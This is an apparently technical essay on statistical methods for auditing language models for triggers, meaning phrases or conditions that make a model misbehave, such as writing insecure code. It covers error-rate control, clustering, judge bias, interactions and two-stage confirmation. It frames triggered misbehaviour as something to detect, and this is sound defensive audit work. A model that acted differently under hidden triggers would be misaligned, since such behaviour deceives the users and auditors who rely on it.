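An auditor who intends to tell a developer that a particular phrase makes its model write insecure code should control the family-wise error rate, because the accusation is wrong if that one trigger is false, even if the others on the list are real. Benjamini and Yekutieli make a similar distinction for trials of several treatments against one control, where they advise family-wise control if the trial alone will decide which treatment to recommend.

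If the auditor makes only the weaker claim that the model has some trigger, without naming it, Benjamini–Hochberg is enough to limit the chance of a false accusation to q, because the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate when there are no triggers.

The false discovery rate is the more natural choice for a shortlist. Benjamini and Hochberg give the example of drug screening, where researchers want to find as many promising chemicals as possible without burdening the next stage with too many false leads. Benjamini and Yekutieli add that q can be higher in such screening than the usual level for a single test. An auditor who plans to retest every entry might reasonably accept a q of 20%.

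But plain Benjamini–Hochberg can be stricter than Bonferroni. With ten outputs per cell, its power is 6.5%, compared with 38% for Bonferroni when the auditor accepts an average of two false triggers. An auditor who can retest only a fixed number of false leads may find it more useful to limit their number than their share. With Fisher's test and separate control arms, a discrete version of Benjamini–Hochberg is better than either method.

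The auditor has to choose which error rate to control before seeing the results. Lazic points out that researchers who find nothing under family-wise control are free to switch to the false discovery rate, and that this freedom weakens the protection the correction is meant to give.

### A fairness audit

Finding which groups of people an algorithm treats differently is much the same problem as searching for triggers. In *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026) calculate a p-value for each group with empirical likelihood, which does not assume a particular distribution for the data, and then apply Benjamini–Hochberg to the p-values. They call the false discovery rate the "false flagging rate".

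They audited COMPAS, a tool that scores US defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. They counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending, and measured how often these predictions were correct in each group. Their null hypothesis was that a group's rate exceeded the rate for white defendants by no more than one percentage point. The procedure flagged one group, African-American men under 25. In a second analysis, they looked for groups more than one percentage point below the overall average, and flagged women under 25 and white defendants over 45.

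The one-point tolerance is worth copying. With enough outputs, a trigger audit will detect conditions that change the rate of misbehaviour by a trivial amount, and a tolerance keeps them off the list.

The first analysis flagged only one group, so that group's p-value must have been at or below q/m. It would therefore have passed Bonferroni at the same level, and the finding doesn't depend on the more lenient criterion. The second analysis is less well supported because it compares each group with an average that includes all of them. A high rate in one group then pushes the others below the average, which is a form of negative dependence.

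Tang and colleagues prove that the false flagging rate stays below its limit as the sample grows, provided that the groups don't overlap. They add that this still holds when the auditor estimates the reference rate from data. But their COMPAS groups appear to overlap, since some combine sex and age and others combine race and age. When they simulated the false flagging rate, it was at most 1.6%, against a limit of 5%, but they used only two groups, which is little evidence about a search through hundreds. Their p-values also rely on large samples. The first COMPAS comparison used 2,174 defendants, whereas an auditor with ten outputs per cell needs an exact test.

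Their summary also does not match their analysis. They describe the findings as a higher rate of positive predictions for young African-American men and a lower rate for white women. But they measured how often positive predictions were correct, not how often COMPAS made them, and white women were not among the groups they flagged.

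## Why more samples may not lower the false discovery rate

Collecting more outputs for every candidate makes real triggers easier to detect, but it doesn't make a test at a fixed significance level less likely to flag harmless candidates. An ideal 5% test flags 5% of harmless candidates whether each arm has 50 outputs or 50,000.

### The limit at full power

Let π₀ be the share of candidates that are harmless and π₁ the share that are real triggers. Out of m candidates, π₀ × m are harmless, and each passes with a probability equal to the actual size of the test. The audit therefore reports π₀ × m × size false triggers on average, and π₁ × m × power real ones. Dividing the false triggers by the total removes m:

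false share = (π₀ × size) / (π₀ × size + π₁ × power)

*P-values* (2016) gives the same formula but calls π₁ the "prevalence". Since m cancels, testing 2,000 candidates instead of 200 of the same quality would produce ten times as many false triggers, but the false share would stay the same. This share is close to the false discovery rate unless the lists are often very short or empty.

More outputs raise the power, but power can't exceed 1. In the invented audit, π₀ is 0.98 and π₁ is 0.02. An ideal 5% test with 80% power has a false share of 75%. With unlimited outputs, the test would find all four real triggers, along with the same 9.8 false ones. The false share would then be 9.8/13.8, or 71%, which is only four percentage points lower.

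### More outputs can make the list worse

With Fisher's exact test, the share of flagged triggers that are false rises as the auditor collects more outputs, because the test's actual false positive rate starts far below the nominal 5% and climbs towards it.

| Outputs per arm (n) | Actual size | False triggers expected | Real triggers expected | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03% | 0.05 | 0.9 | 6% |
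| 10 | 0.45% | 0.9 | 2.6 | 25% |
| 20 | 0.84% | 1.6 | 3.8 | 30% |
| 50 | 2.4% | 4.8 | 4.0 | 54% |
| 100 | 3.1% | 6.1 | 4.0 | 60% |
| No limit | 5% | 9.8 | 4.0 | 71% |

Going from 20 to 100 outputs per arm requires 32,000 more outputs across the audit. On average, these extra outputs add 0.2 real triggers to the list and more than four false ones.

With five outputs per arm, the auditor misses three of the four real triggers on average. The false discovery rate is lower only because Fisher's test is, in effect, much stricter than 5% when n is small. An auditor who wants a strict test can choose a lower cut-off and keep the larger sample, so the lower rate is not a reason to use small samples.

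Larger samples also don't protect an auditor who analyses each candidate in several ways and reports the best result. Mandl, Becker-Pennrich and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment*, measured this with hospital records of 3,163 neurosurgical operations. They listed 48 reasonable ways to analyse whether the oxygen level in a patient's blood during surgery affects later complications. The analyses differed in how they handled missing values, estimated unmeasured oxygen levels, summarised each patient's readings and tested for an association. The researchers then replaced the real complications with random ones, so that any association was false, and repeated the randomisation and analyses 1,000 times at each sample size.

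At least one of the 48 analyses was significant at the 5% level in about 70% of the data sets with 100 operations and 76% of those with 3,000. With 1,000 data sets of each size, this six-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Some of the analyses used Fisher's test, which may account for part of the rise.

If the 48 analyses had been independent, the rate would have been about 91%. They overlap heavily, so Bonferroni was stricter than necessary. The minP adjustment allows for overlap and held the rate at 5% for every sample size. The auditor who tried 12 combinations of wording, measure and cut-off for each condition could use minP to turn each candidate's 12 p-values into one, then use Bonferroni to correct across the 200 candidates.

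### Many outputs from a few prompts

Auditors often get a large sample by running a few prompts many times. Outputs from the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so each additional one adds less information than an output from a new prompt would.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance as the share of the total variation in outcomes that comes from differences between prompts. Suppose the model misbehaves 37% of the time on about a quarter of the prompts and never on the others. Its overall rate is then 10%, and ρ is about 0.3.

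Let σ² be the variance of one output. The average of k independent outputs has variance σ²/k. If the k outputs come from one prompt, every pair of them also has covariance ρσ², and adding these k(k − 1) covariances gives

variance of the average = (σ²/k) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The factor 1 + (k − 1)ρ is the design effect. Leslie Kish introduced it in 1965 for surveys that interview several people in each household or district, and *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to language models. Dividing the number of outputs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent outputs that would provide the same amount of information.

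Suppose the auditor runs ten prompts with the condition 20 times each, and ten other prompts without it 20 times each. With ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 200 outputs in each arm carry about as much information as 30 independent ones. A test that treats all 200 as independent underestimates the standard error by a factor of √6.7, or 2.6. Its cut-off of 1.645 estimated standard errors is therefore only 0.64 true standard errors, which a harmless candidate exceeds about 26% of the time. The table repeats this calculation, which uses a normal approximation, for other values of k.

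| Outputs per prompt (k) | Design effect | Effective outputs from ten prompts | False positive rate of a nominal 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 5% |
| 5 | 2.2 | 23 | 13% |
| 20 | 6.7 | 30 | 26% |
| 100 | 30.7 | 33 | 38% |
| No limit | – | 33 | 50% |

Running each prompt more often can't raise the effective sample size above 1/ρ per prompt, where ρ is the correlation between outputs from the same prompt. But if the test treats those outputs as independent, its false positive rate keeps rising. With enough outputs, it will almost always find a significant difference between the two groups of ten prompts, even if the condition has no effect. By chance, the group with the condition will have the higher rate of misbehaviour half the time.

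At k = 20, the invented audit would report about 51 false triggers, so even if it found all four real ones, 93% of the list would be false. A Bonferroni correction wouldn't fix this, because by the same approximation a harmless candidate would pass its cut-off of 0.00025 about 9% of the time, leaving about 17 false triggers.

Correlations of this size occur in practice. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models mention individual people, measured a correlation of 0.258 with 20 outputs per prompt, so its 2,400 outputs carried only as much information as 407 independent ones. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), an industrial maintenance benchmark, each rule produces about 45 questions and the correlation is around 0.9. The design effect is therefore about 40, and the benchmark carries as much information as roughly 130 independent questions. Accounting for this widens a typical 95% confidence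 interval from ±1.2 to ±7.5 percentage points, and none of the differences between the closest top models remains significant. For one measurement in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), treating every output as independent would inflate the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

The invented audit uses the same prompts in both arms, which removes much of the problem because differences between prompts then affect both arms equally. *Who Gets Named* compares models that all answered the same prompts. Sharing prompts makes that comparison more precise, so a design effect would correct in the wrong direction. But the condition's effect can also vary between prompts. A harmless phrase might raise the rate of misbehaviour on some prompts and lower it on others, with no effect on average. Ten prompts may happen to include mostly those on which the rate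 rises, and running them again will only confirm the result for those ten.

A valid test has to treat the prompt as the unit. The auditor can calculate the difference between the two arms for each prompt, then randomly flip the signs of these differences to see how large an average arises by chance. Ten prompts allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of signs, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.00098, which is too high for Bonferroni with 200 candidates. With 12 prompts the minimum is 0.00024, which just passes. The usual alternative, a standard error adjusted for clustering, needs many more clusters. *GYROval* (2026) cites a common minimum of about 50, and reports that tests at a nominal 5% level reject 8% to 12% of true null hypotheses with 11 to 20 clusters.

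If the budget allows 200 outputs per arm, running 200 different prompts once each is therefore much better than running ten prompts 20 times each. Repeating a prompt is useful mainly for measuring how reliably that prompt produces the behaviour.

Reports should give results for prompts and outputs separately. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 harmful prompts. For four prompts, at least one response scored as more harmful than a fixed refusal. The 95% confidence interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. The rate per response matters because users receive responses, but it can't be calculated because the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 responses scored as more harmful than the refusal. The paper also notes that putting an effective sample size into an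 exact binomial formula is only an approximation.

### Judges that make different errors under different conditions

Even with hundreds of independent prompts, an auditor can mistake a harmless candidate for a trigger because of how they measure misbehaviour. Auditors usually use a language model to score responses, and it may make more mistakes when the candidate condition is present.

Suppose the invented model misbehaves in 10% of outputs both with and without a certain phrase. The judge catches all misbehaviour, but wrongly flags 2% of the harmless outputs without the phrase and 5% of those with it. The measured rates are then 11.8% and 14.5%, a difference due entirely to the judge's errors. With 1,000 outputs per arm, a test at the 5% level identifies the phrase as a trigger a little more than half the time. With 10,000, the difference is measured more precisely, so the phrase passes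 even Bonferroni's cut-off about 98% of the time.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows how convincing such an error can look. It uses 860 essays on four topics by US students learning English. Trained human raters had scored the four topics almost equally, with a p-value of 0.47 for the difference. Six language models then scored every essay, and Arawjo averaged their scores. On a sample of 30 essays per topic, the average agreed with the human scores at a weighted kappa of 0.66. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect, and researchers conventionally call 0.66 "substantial". But a test on the models' scores gave a p-value of 0.00019, and three of the six pairs of topics differed significantly after Holm's correction.

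On a five-point scale, the judges scored essays on "Being busy" 0.15 points too high and essays on "Distance learning" 0.06 points too low. Holm's correction can't remove such errors, because they aren't due to chance.

Arawjo chose these topics because their human scores were so similar, so the example shows that a good judge can produce a false finding but not how often this happens. His simulations address the frequency more directly. With scores on a five-point scale, the risk of false positives was highest when agreement between judge and humans was almost perfect (0.80 to 0.90), probably because a small, consistent bias is easier to detect when the judge makes few other errors. With yes-or-no judgements, better agreement reduced the risk, but the false positive rate was still about 37% in one case with a kappa of 0.81. This can happen because kappa reflects how often the judge is wrong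 overall and can miss a difference in error rates between the arms, which is what biases the test.

His remedy is prediction-powered inference, which corrects the judge with a random sample of human labels from each arm. For an average score, the estimate is

corrected average = judge's average over all outputs + average of (human score − judge's score) over the labelled outputs

The second term estimates the judge's bias in that arm, and the confidence interval includes the uncertainty of this estimate. Arawjo's software package, *evalstats*, applies the method to nine common tests. On the essays, the corrected p-value was 0.31. He repeated the analysis 300 times, each time choosing at random which essays received human scores, and the corrected test was significant in 5% of the runs, the intended rate. Tests on the uncorrected scores would have given a false positive every time.

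The correction makes human labels the scarce resource. If N_lab of N outputs have labels and r is the correlation between judge and human scores, the effective number of labels is

N_eff = N_lab / (1 − r² × (1 − N_lab/N))

In the essay example, r² was 0.42, so 30 labels per topic were as informative as 47 would have been without the judge. Even with unlimited judged essays, that number would have risen only to about 52. Labelling 30 outputs in each arm for 200 candidates takes considerable work, so it makes sense to label outputs only for candidates that pass the first test. The labelled outputs must still be a random sample within each arm.

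Repeated ratings from the same judge are a poor substitute for independent ones. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of one item by the same model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings on one benchmark. Repetition also doesn't reduce a bias that all the ratings share. Hiding which condition produced each output from the judge is more useful and takes almost no effort, but the outputs may still reveal it.

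### Two ordinary effects that look like a combined trigger

An auditor may suspect that two features matter only in combination, such as a particular language and a political topic. Suppose the model misbehaves 10% of the time normally, 20% with the first feature, 25% with the second and 35% with both. The combination is worse than either feature alone, but its rate is just the normal 10% plus the separate increases of 10 and 15 points. More samples would make the auditor more confident that 35% is higher than 25%, and so more confident in a combined trigger that doesn't exist.

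*LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) found this mistake in many studies of how language models treat people with several minority identities. Such studies commonly flag a combination of identities if its results differ more from the average than those of each identity alone. Suppose a model attributes three more points of anxiety than average to women, and four more points of depression than average to Muslims. If the effects add, a Muslim woman is three points from the average on anxiety and four on depression. Her overall distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5, which exceeds both, so the rule flags the combination even though the two identities don't interact.

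Rahul and colleagues measured how often this happens by building 150 data sets in which identities had separate effects but no combined ones. Each data set had 738 pairs of identities to test. The usual rule flagged an average of 66.1 pairs per data set, all of them false, and it flagged at least one pair in every data set.

The problem is the null hypothesis the usual rule tests against. The rule judges significance by shuffling identities among people, which removes the separate effects of the conditions as well as their combined effects. Almost any combination looks significant compared with data in which identity has no effect. Shuffling is the right way to test whether a condition matters, but not whether two conditions do more together than separately.

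The researchers' own method, ADDIS, fits a model in which each identity has a separate effect and the effects add up, then measures how far each pair is from the model's prediction. To estimate how large these differences would be by chance, it keeps the predictions and randomly flips the signs of the errors around them, which preserves the separate effects and cancels any combined ones. ADDIS flagged 0.09 false pairs per data set. When the researchers planted real combined effects, it found 84% of them, compared with 32% for the usual rule with the same sign-flipping method.

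They also compared several corrections for multiple comparisons, using a regression that tests each pair for a combined effect on each outcome. The table shows the results for scores on nine psychological scales.

| Test and correction | Data sets with a false flag when nothing was planted | Planted effects found | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, Bonferroni | 36% | 78% | 93% |
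| Regression, Holm | 36% | 78% | 92% |
| Regression, Benjamini–Hochberg | 38% | 89% | 64% |
| Regression with robust errors, Bonferroni | 9% | 76% | 98% |
| ADDIS | 9% | 84% | 99% |

Holm changed almost nothing, and Benjamini–Hochberg found more real effects but also many more false ones. Replacing the standard errors made much more difference than replacing the correction, because a correction can't fix p-values that are already wrong. Ordinary standard errors assume that answers vary equally in every group, an assumption robust ones avoid. On individual questionnaire items, the regression with ordinary errors flagged at least one false effect in every data set under all three corrections. With robust errors and Bonferroni, it did so in 3.3% of data sets.

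Rahul and colleagues acknowledge that the planted effects in this comparison favour ADDIS because they copied those effects from pairs that ADDIS had flagged in real data. But the false flags that occurred when nothing was planted don't depend on that choice.

To test a combined trigger, an auditor should collect outputs under all four conditions (neither feature, each one alone, and both) and compare the rate when both are present with the rate predicted from the other three. The prediction depends on the scale. In the example above, adding percentage points gives 35% and multiplying odds gives 43%, so the auditor has to choose the scale before looking at the results.

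### Effects too small to matter

Almost any change to a prompt changes a model's behaviour a little. In Rahul and colleagues' audit of 13 open models, each imaginary person appeared in one of 50 short scenes, such as a queue at an office. In all 13 models, the largest scene effect was greater than the largest identity effect. Rounding answers to whole numbers also creates small effects. Suppose a model's underlying score is 2.2, and two identities each add 0.2. Either one alone gives 2.4, which rounds to 2, but both together give 2.6, which rounds to 3. In Rahul and colleagues' simulated data, rounding created some combined effect of this kind in at least 660 of the 738 pairs, though only about three per data set were large enough that ADDIS would probably detect them.

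A large enough sample detects even very small effects. Suppose 98 of the 196 harmless candidates in the invented audit actually raise the rate of misbehaviour from 10% to 11%. With 10,000 outputs per arm, a test at the 5% level would flag about 73 of those 98. With 50,000 per arm, even a Bonferroni-corrected test would flag about 93. These candidates do change the rate, so strictly speaking they are triggers and flagging them is not an error. But a list with 93 such entries would be of little use for finding the four triggers that matter.

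A minimum-effect null hypothesis, such as the one-point tolerance in the COMPAS audit, keeps candidates with small effects off the list. The auditor tests whether a condition's effect exceeds a chosen size, so a candidate with a smaller effect becomes less likely to pass as the sample grows.

Fisher's test can handle such a hypothesis if the auditor states the minimum as an odds ratio, ψ. The odds of misbehaviour are the rate divided by one minus the rate, and ψ is the odds with the condition divided by the odds without it. Given a total of s misbehaving outputs, the chance that exactly a of them are in the arm with the condition is proportional to

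C(n, a) × C(n, s − a) × ψ^a

The normal rate still cancels out, and ψ = 1 gives the ordinary test. With ψ = 2, the auditor reports a candidate only if there is good evidence that it more than doubles the odds, which would raise a normal rate of 10% to above 18%. With ten outputs per arm, a result of 7 against 0 has a p-value of 0.0015 in the ordinary test and 0.013 with ψ = 2. A real trigger in the invented audit has an odds ratio of 13.5, so the test will still detect it given enough outputs. By a normal approximation, its typical result comes close to Bonferroni's cut-off at about 50 outputs per arm.

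Rahul and colleagues show a practical way to choose the minimum. They changed two details that they didn't expect to interact, from adult to senior citizen and from middle class to upper middle class, and used the small but nonzero combined effect as a baseline. Changing a heterosexual man to a queer transgender person had a combined effect about five times as large, which exceeded the baseline in all 13 models, while changing him to a queer woman exceeded it in only five. An auditor looking for triggers could test a few phrases that should be irrelevant and set the minimum above the largest effect they produce.

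### Where more samples help

More samples lower the false share if the auditor also lowers the cut-off. Rearranging the formula for the false share shows how low the actual size must be to keep the share at or below q:

size ≤ power × q/(1 − q) × π₁/π₀

With full power and a target false discovery rate of q = 10%, the significance threshold in the hypothetical audit can be at most 0.0023, about one twentieth of the usual 5%. At 50% power, the limit is half that. Calculating the limit requires π₁, the share of candidate triggers that are real, which the auditor doesn't know. The Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg procedures can be used without it.

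A stricter cut-off misses most real triggers when n is small, but it detects more of them as the number of outputs grows. The expected number of false triggers still stays low, at no more than 0.049 for any n with Bonferroni's cut-off of 0.00025.

| Outputs per arm (n) | Power at 0.00025 | Real triggers expected | Highest possible false share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9% | 0.08 | 39% |
| 20 | 37% | 1.5 | 3.2% |
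| 30 | 71% | 2.8 | 1.7% |
| No limit | 100% | 4.0 | 1.2% |

With very few outputs per candidate, no cut-off is strict enough to make the false discovery rate low. *Sample size and positive false discovery rate control for multiple testing* (Chi, 2007) studies how many observations each test needs before a low false share among reported findings is possible. An auditor who knows both rates of misbehaviour can calculate this number for the invented audit. An output is six times as likely to misbehave under a real trigger (60%) as under a harmless candidate (10%), so n outputs are 6^n times as likely to all misbehave. Harmless candidates outnumber real triggers by 49 to 1, so the false share among candidates whose outputs all misbehave is 49/(49 + 6^n). This is 89% for one output, 58% for two, 18% for three and 3.6% for four. Because misbehaviour in every output is the strongest possible evidence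 of a trigger, an auditor with three outputs per candidate can't get the false share below 18%, however strict the test. Four outputs make a share below 10% possible, but only 13% of real triggers produce misbehaviour in all four.

Genetics has the same difficulty. *Size, power and false discovery rates* (2007) estimates the probability that each gene in a study has no connection with the disease, given its test result. An average of about 0.20 among the genes that do have a connection would indicate good power. In a study of prostate cancer, the average was 0.68, so a typical relevant gene looked more likely to be irrelevant than relevant. More patients would have helped, but loosening the cut-off would have admitted mostly irrelevant genes.

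A higher share of real triggers among the candidates also lowers the false discovery rate. With 20 real triggers among the 200 instead of four, the 71% limit would fall to 31%. An auditor can try to raise this share by dropping implausible candidates before seeing any outputs, then test the rest with more outputs each. The invented audit with ten outputs per arm uses 4,000 outputs and, with Bonferroni and Fisher's test, finds 0.08 real triggers on average. With the same 4,000 outputs, the auditor could test 50 candidates with 40 outputs per arm. Bonferroni's cut-off would then be 0.001, and the power would be above 90%. Even if dropping 150 candidates meant losing three of the four real triggers, the audit of 50 candidates would probably find the remaining one, while the audit of 200 would most likely find none.

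## Confirming triggers on fresh data

The candidate with the largest measured effect in an audit usually has a smaller true effect. Each measured effect is the true effect plus sampling error, and the largest of 200 measured effects tends to have a positive error. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The simplest remedy is to measure the effect again on a holdout, a set of outputs not used to choose the candidate.

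In the invented audit with n = 20, the strongest of the 196 harmless candidates will on average show 26 percentage points more misbehaviour with the condition than without it. Its true effect is zero, so its difference on fresh outputs will average zero.

A cut-off also exaggerates real effects. With 20 outputs per arm, a difference must be at least 25 points to pass Fisher's test at the 5% level. A weak trigger that raises misbehaviour from 10% to 20% therefore looks at least two and a half times as strong as it is whenever it passes. With ten outputs per arm and Bonferroni's cut-off, a trigger with a true difference of 50 points passes only if the measured difference is at least 90.

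Leaderboards of language models have the same problem, because the model in first place got there partly by luck. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues measured the effect on 14 benchmarks in *SOTA or Luck?* (2026). They split each benchmark's tasks in half at random, 200 times, ranking the models on one half and rescoring them on the other. Averaged across the benchmarks, the top model scored 2.38 points higher on the half used for ranking than on the other half, and the models ranked second to fifth scored 1.1 to 1.4 points higher.

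The exaggeration shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many tasks. Xu and colleagues also estimate it without new data. They repeatedly draw a smaller sample of the tasks, rank the models again, and record how far the top model's score on the sample exceeds its score on all the tasks. They then rescale the average excess to account for the smaller sample and subtract it from the original top score. This cut the exaggeration from 2.38 points to 0.73. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the correction lowers the scores of the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of the increases were smaller than the correction.

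### Why the same outputs can't confirm a trigger

Repeating a test on the same outputs only gives the same p-value again. A subtler and more likely mistake is to screen all the candidates and then retest the survivors on the same outputs, correcting only for the number of survivors.

Suppose an ideal test at the 5% level flags all four real triggers and, on average, 9.8 of the 196 harmless candidates. The auditor then retests these candidates, about 14 in all, at a threshold of 0.05/14, or 0.0036. If the retest uses the same outputs, the p-values don't change, so any of the 196 harmless candidates with a p-value below 0.0036 passes both tests. The auditor can expect 0.7 false triggers and has a 50% chance of at least one. With fresh outputs, the 9.8 harmless candidates that passed the first test must pass a second, independent test. The expected number of false triggers falls to 0.035, and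 the chance of at least one is about 3.4%.

*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this circular analysis, or double dipping. Its example is a study in which a treatment has no significant effect on a population of neurons. The researchers then group the neurons by their activity before the treatment and find a significant difference between the groups, with quiet neurons becoming more active. Some of those neurons were probably quiet only by chance during the first measurement, so their activity would have risen without any treatment.

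Reusing data isn't always a mistake. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* objects to the blanket rule that a hypothesis test may use data only once, and cites a narrower rule that reuse invalidates a test when the test statistic depends on the selection criterion under the null hypothesis. Selecting candidates by the size of the difference creates this dependence, but Tarone's method avoids it by selecting them only by their totals.

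### Screening and then retesting

A two-stage design screens candidates with a lenient test, then confirms the promising ones with a strict test on fresh outputs. In the invented audit, the auditor screens all 200 candidates at the 5% level with n = 20. On average, 3.8 real triggers and about 1.6 harmless candidates pass. The auditor then collects 20 new outputs per arm for each survivor and tests it at 0.05 divided by the number of survivors, so with five survivors the cut-off is 0.01.

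A real trigger passes the screen 95% of the time and the retest 82% of the time, so about 78% of real triggers survive both, or 77% after averaging over the varying number of survivors. The retest adds about 220 outputs to the screen's 8,000, an increase of less than 3%. At a normal misbehaviour rate of 10%, a false trigger survives both stages in about one audit in 1,500.

| Design | Total outputs | Real triggers found |
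|---|---|---|
| One stage, Bonferroni, n = 20 | 8,000 | 37% |
| One stage, Bonferroni, n = 30 | 12,000 | 71% |
| Screen with n = 20, retest with n = 20 | about 8,220 | 78% |
| Screen with n = 20, retest with n = 40 | about 8,440 | about 95% |

A larger retest catches more triggers with few extra outputs, because it tests only the few candidates that passed the screen. With 40 outputs per arm in the retest, nearly all the missed triggers failed the screen.

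The two-stage design is most useful when each candidate needs its own control arm. The earlier design, with one large shared control arm, already has 88% power with 3,855 outputs, but an auditor using it would still want fresh outputs to estimate how strong the triggers are.

With 20 outputs per arm in the retest, about 29% of the survivors that fail it are real triggers, so a failed retest does not rule a candidate out. The auditor can collect more outputs for the failed candidates, but each further attempt gives a harmless candidate another chance to pass. The auditor must therefore set the number of attempts in advance and correct for it.

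Fresh outputs also give an unbiased estimate of each surviving trigger's effect, but only if the auditor reports the estimate whether or not the trigger passes. Reporting only the triggers that pass brings back some of the exaggeration. With 20 outputs per arm and a cut-off of 0.01, for example, a difference must be at least 35 percentage points to pass.

### Why the second correction covers only the survivors

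Suppose the screen is over and K candidates have survived, K₀ of them harmless. The fresh outputs are independent of everything in the screen, so each harmless survivor still has at most a 0.05/K chance of passing the retest. The chance that any of them passes is therefore at most

K₀ × 0.05/K ≤ 0.05

This bound holds for every possible outcome of the screen, so it also holds overall. The other candidates don't count because the auditor won't retest or report them.

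*Cross-screening in observational studies that test many hypotheses* (2017) applies the same argument in both directions. It uses each half of the data to choose hypotheses, then tests them on the other half with an error allowance of α/2, so the two allowances add up to α. Both halves are used for testing as well as screening, but the tests on each half have to meet a stricter cut-off.

The argument fails if the two stages are not independent. *Analysis of error control in large scale two-stage multiple hypothesis testing* (2017) warns that an analyst can't in general "forget" about the screening stage. Splitting the data is the most obvious way to make the stages independent, but there are others. Jonker, van Schijndel and Cator (2024), in *Two-stage testing for interactions in a high dimensional setting*, present a method for finding pairs of genetic markers that act in combination. A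 million markers form about 500 billion pairs, so the method first tests each marker alone, then tests and corrects for only the pairs of surviving markers. Both stages can use all the data because, under the models' assumptions, the estimate of a combined effect is nearly independent of the single-marker estimates in large samples.

Jonker and colleagues point out that all the second-stage tests must be independent of all the first-stage results together. It isn't enough for each second-stage test to be independent of the screening results for its own two markers.

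The auditor can then choose any screening level. A lenient level passes more harmless candidates to the retest, which makes the second correction stricter, while a strict level discards more real triggers before the retest.

If the auditor reuses the screen's control arm, the retest is no longer independent of the screen. A harmless candidate often passes the screen because its control arm happened to contain no misbehaviour. If the auditor keeps a control arm of 20 outputs with no misbehaviour and collects new outputs only with the condition, the harmless candidate is about six times as likely to pass the retest at the 0.01 significance level as it would be with a new control arm.

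### Pooling both sets of outputs

Discarding the screening outputs wastes information. An auditor can instead pool each survivor's outputs from both stages, but must then correct for all 200 candidates. *Two-stage analyses of sequence variants in association with quantitative traits* describes this approach in a study of 3,205 genes, where the pooled test still requires correction for all 3,205. *Robust joint analysis allowing for model uncertainty in two-stage genetic association studies* cites work showing that pooling is more powerful than using the second-stage data alone.

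This is valid because the screen can only lower a harmless candidate's chance of being reported. If the auditor had collected the second set of outputs for every candidate and skipped the screen, each harmless candidate would have at most a 0.05/200 chance of getting a pooled p-value low enough to be reported.

In the invented audit, pooling 20 outputs per arm from each stage finds about 88% of real triggers, compared with 78% for the retest alone, and requires no extra outputs. Pooling needs a stricter correction, but the larger sample adds more power than the correction removes. However, the pooled effect estimate still includes the outputs used to select the candidate, so the auditor should estimate the effect from the fresh outputs only.

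### Fresh outputs from fresh prompts

New outputs from the screening prompts can confirm a trigger only for those prompts, so confirming it more widely requires new prompts.

In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) compare a model before and after a change such as fine-tuning. They split their data by prompt, so that all the outputs from one prompt are used either to suggest a difference or to test it. A second language model is given a held-out answer and the proposed difference, and scores which version of the model the answer fits better, without being told which version wrote it. They apply Benjamini–Hochberg to the resulting p-values.

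They also measure how well each difference distinguishes the two models on other groups of prompts. They use AUC, the chance that a random pair of answers, one from each model, is ranked correctly, so guessing would score 0.5. When they gave a model a hidden persona, the average AUC was 0.94 on held-out prompts from the group where the difference was found and 0.88 on the other groups. An auditor who finds a trigger in coding tasks could likewise test it separately on ordinary conversation.

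### JANUS: decoys and a holdout

JANUS, a procedure by Repantis and colleagues, combines a screen based on shuffled data with a check on held-out examples. It starts with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties of test questions and splits the questions into a discovery set and a holdout set. For each property, it calculates the lift, which is the error rate on discovery questions with the property minus the error rate on those without it.

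To see how large a lift can arise by chance, JANUS shuffles a property's yes and no labels among the discovery questions. The result is a decoy, a meaningless property that applies to as many questions as the original. JANUS makes K decoys from the L real properties. For a threshold τ, let R(τ) be the number of real properties whose lift is at least τ in either direction, and D(τ) the number of decoys. Then

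estimated false share = (L/K) × D(τ) / max(1, R(τ))

JANUS uses the smallest threshold that keeps this estimate at or below 10%. For example, with ten properties and 200 decoys, a threshold that six real properties pass is acceptable if at most 12 decoys pass it. The threshold is the same for all properties, although the lift of a rare property varies more by chance.

A selected property must then pass the holdout rule. Its lift on the held-out questions must have the same sign as before and be at least ten percentage points. The held-out set must also contain enough questions with the property and enough without it.

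Repantis and colleagues audited Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 on three sets of questions. The first set contained questions about linked tables, and they had built in the difficulty themselves. The model answered 102 of 160 correctly, and JANUS confirmed six of ten properties. Five of the six involve a long chain of lookups, so they are a single pattern. The sixth was a lower error rate when the needed rows came near the ends of the tables.

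The six lifts show how selection distorts estimates. On the holdout set, the three largest shrank (the lift for long chains fell from 67 to 48 points) and the three smallest grew.

JANUS confirmed nothing on the other two sets, which came from the public benchmarks MuSiQue and LongBench v2. MuSiQue requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and LongBench v2 tests reading of long texts. The model answered 84 of 150 questions correctly on MuSiQue and 56 of 115 on LongBench v2. None of the 7 eligible properties in MuSiQue or the 41 in LongBench v2 passed the discovery stage. SliceLine, a method that searches for groups of questions with high error rates, found some in both benchmarks, with error rates of up to 93% in LongBench v2.

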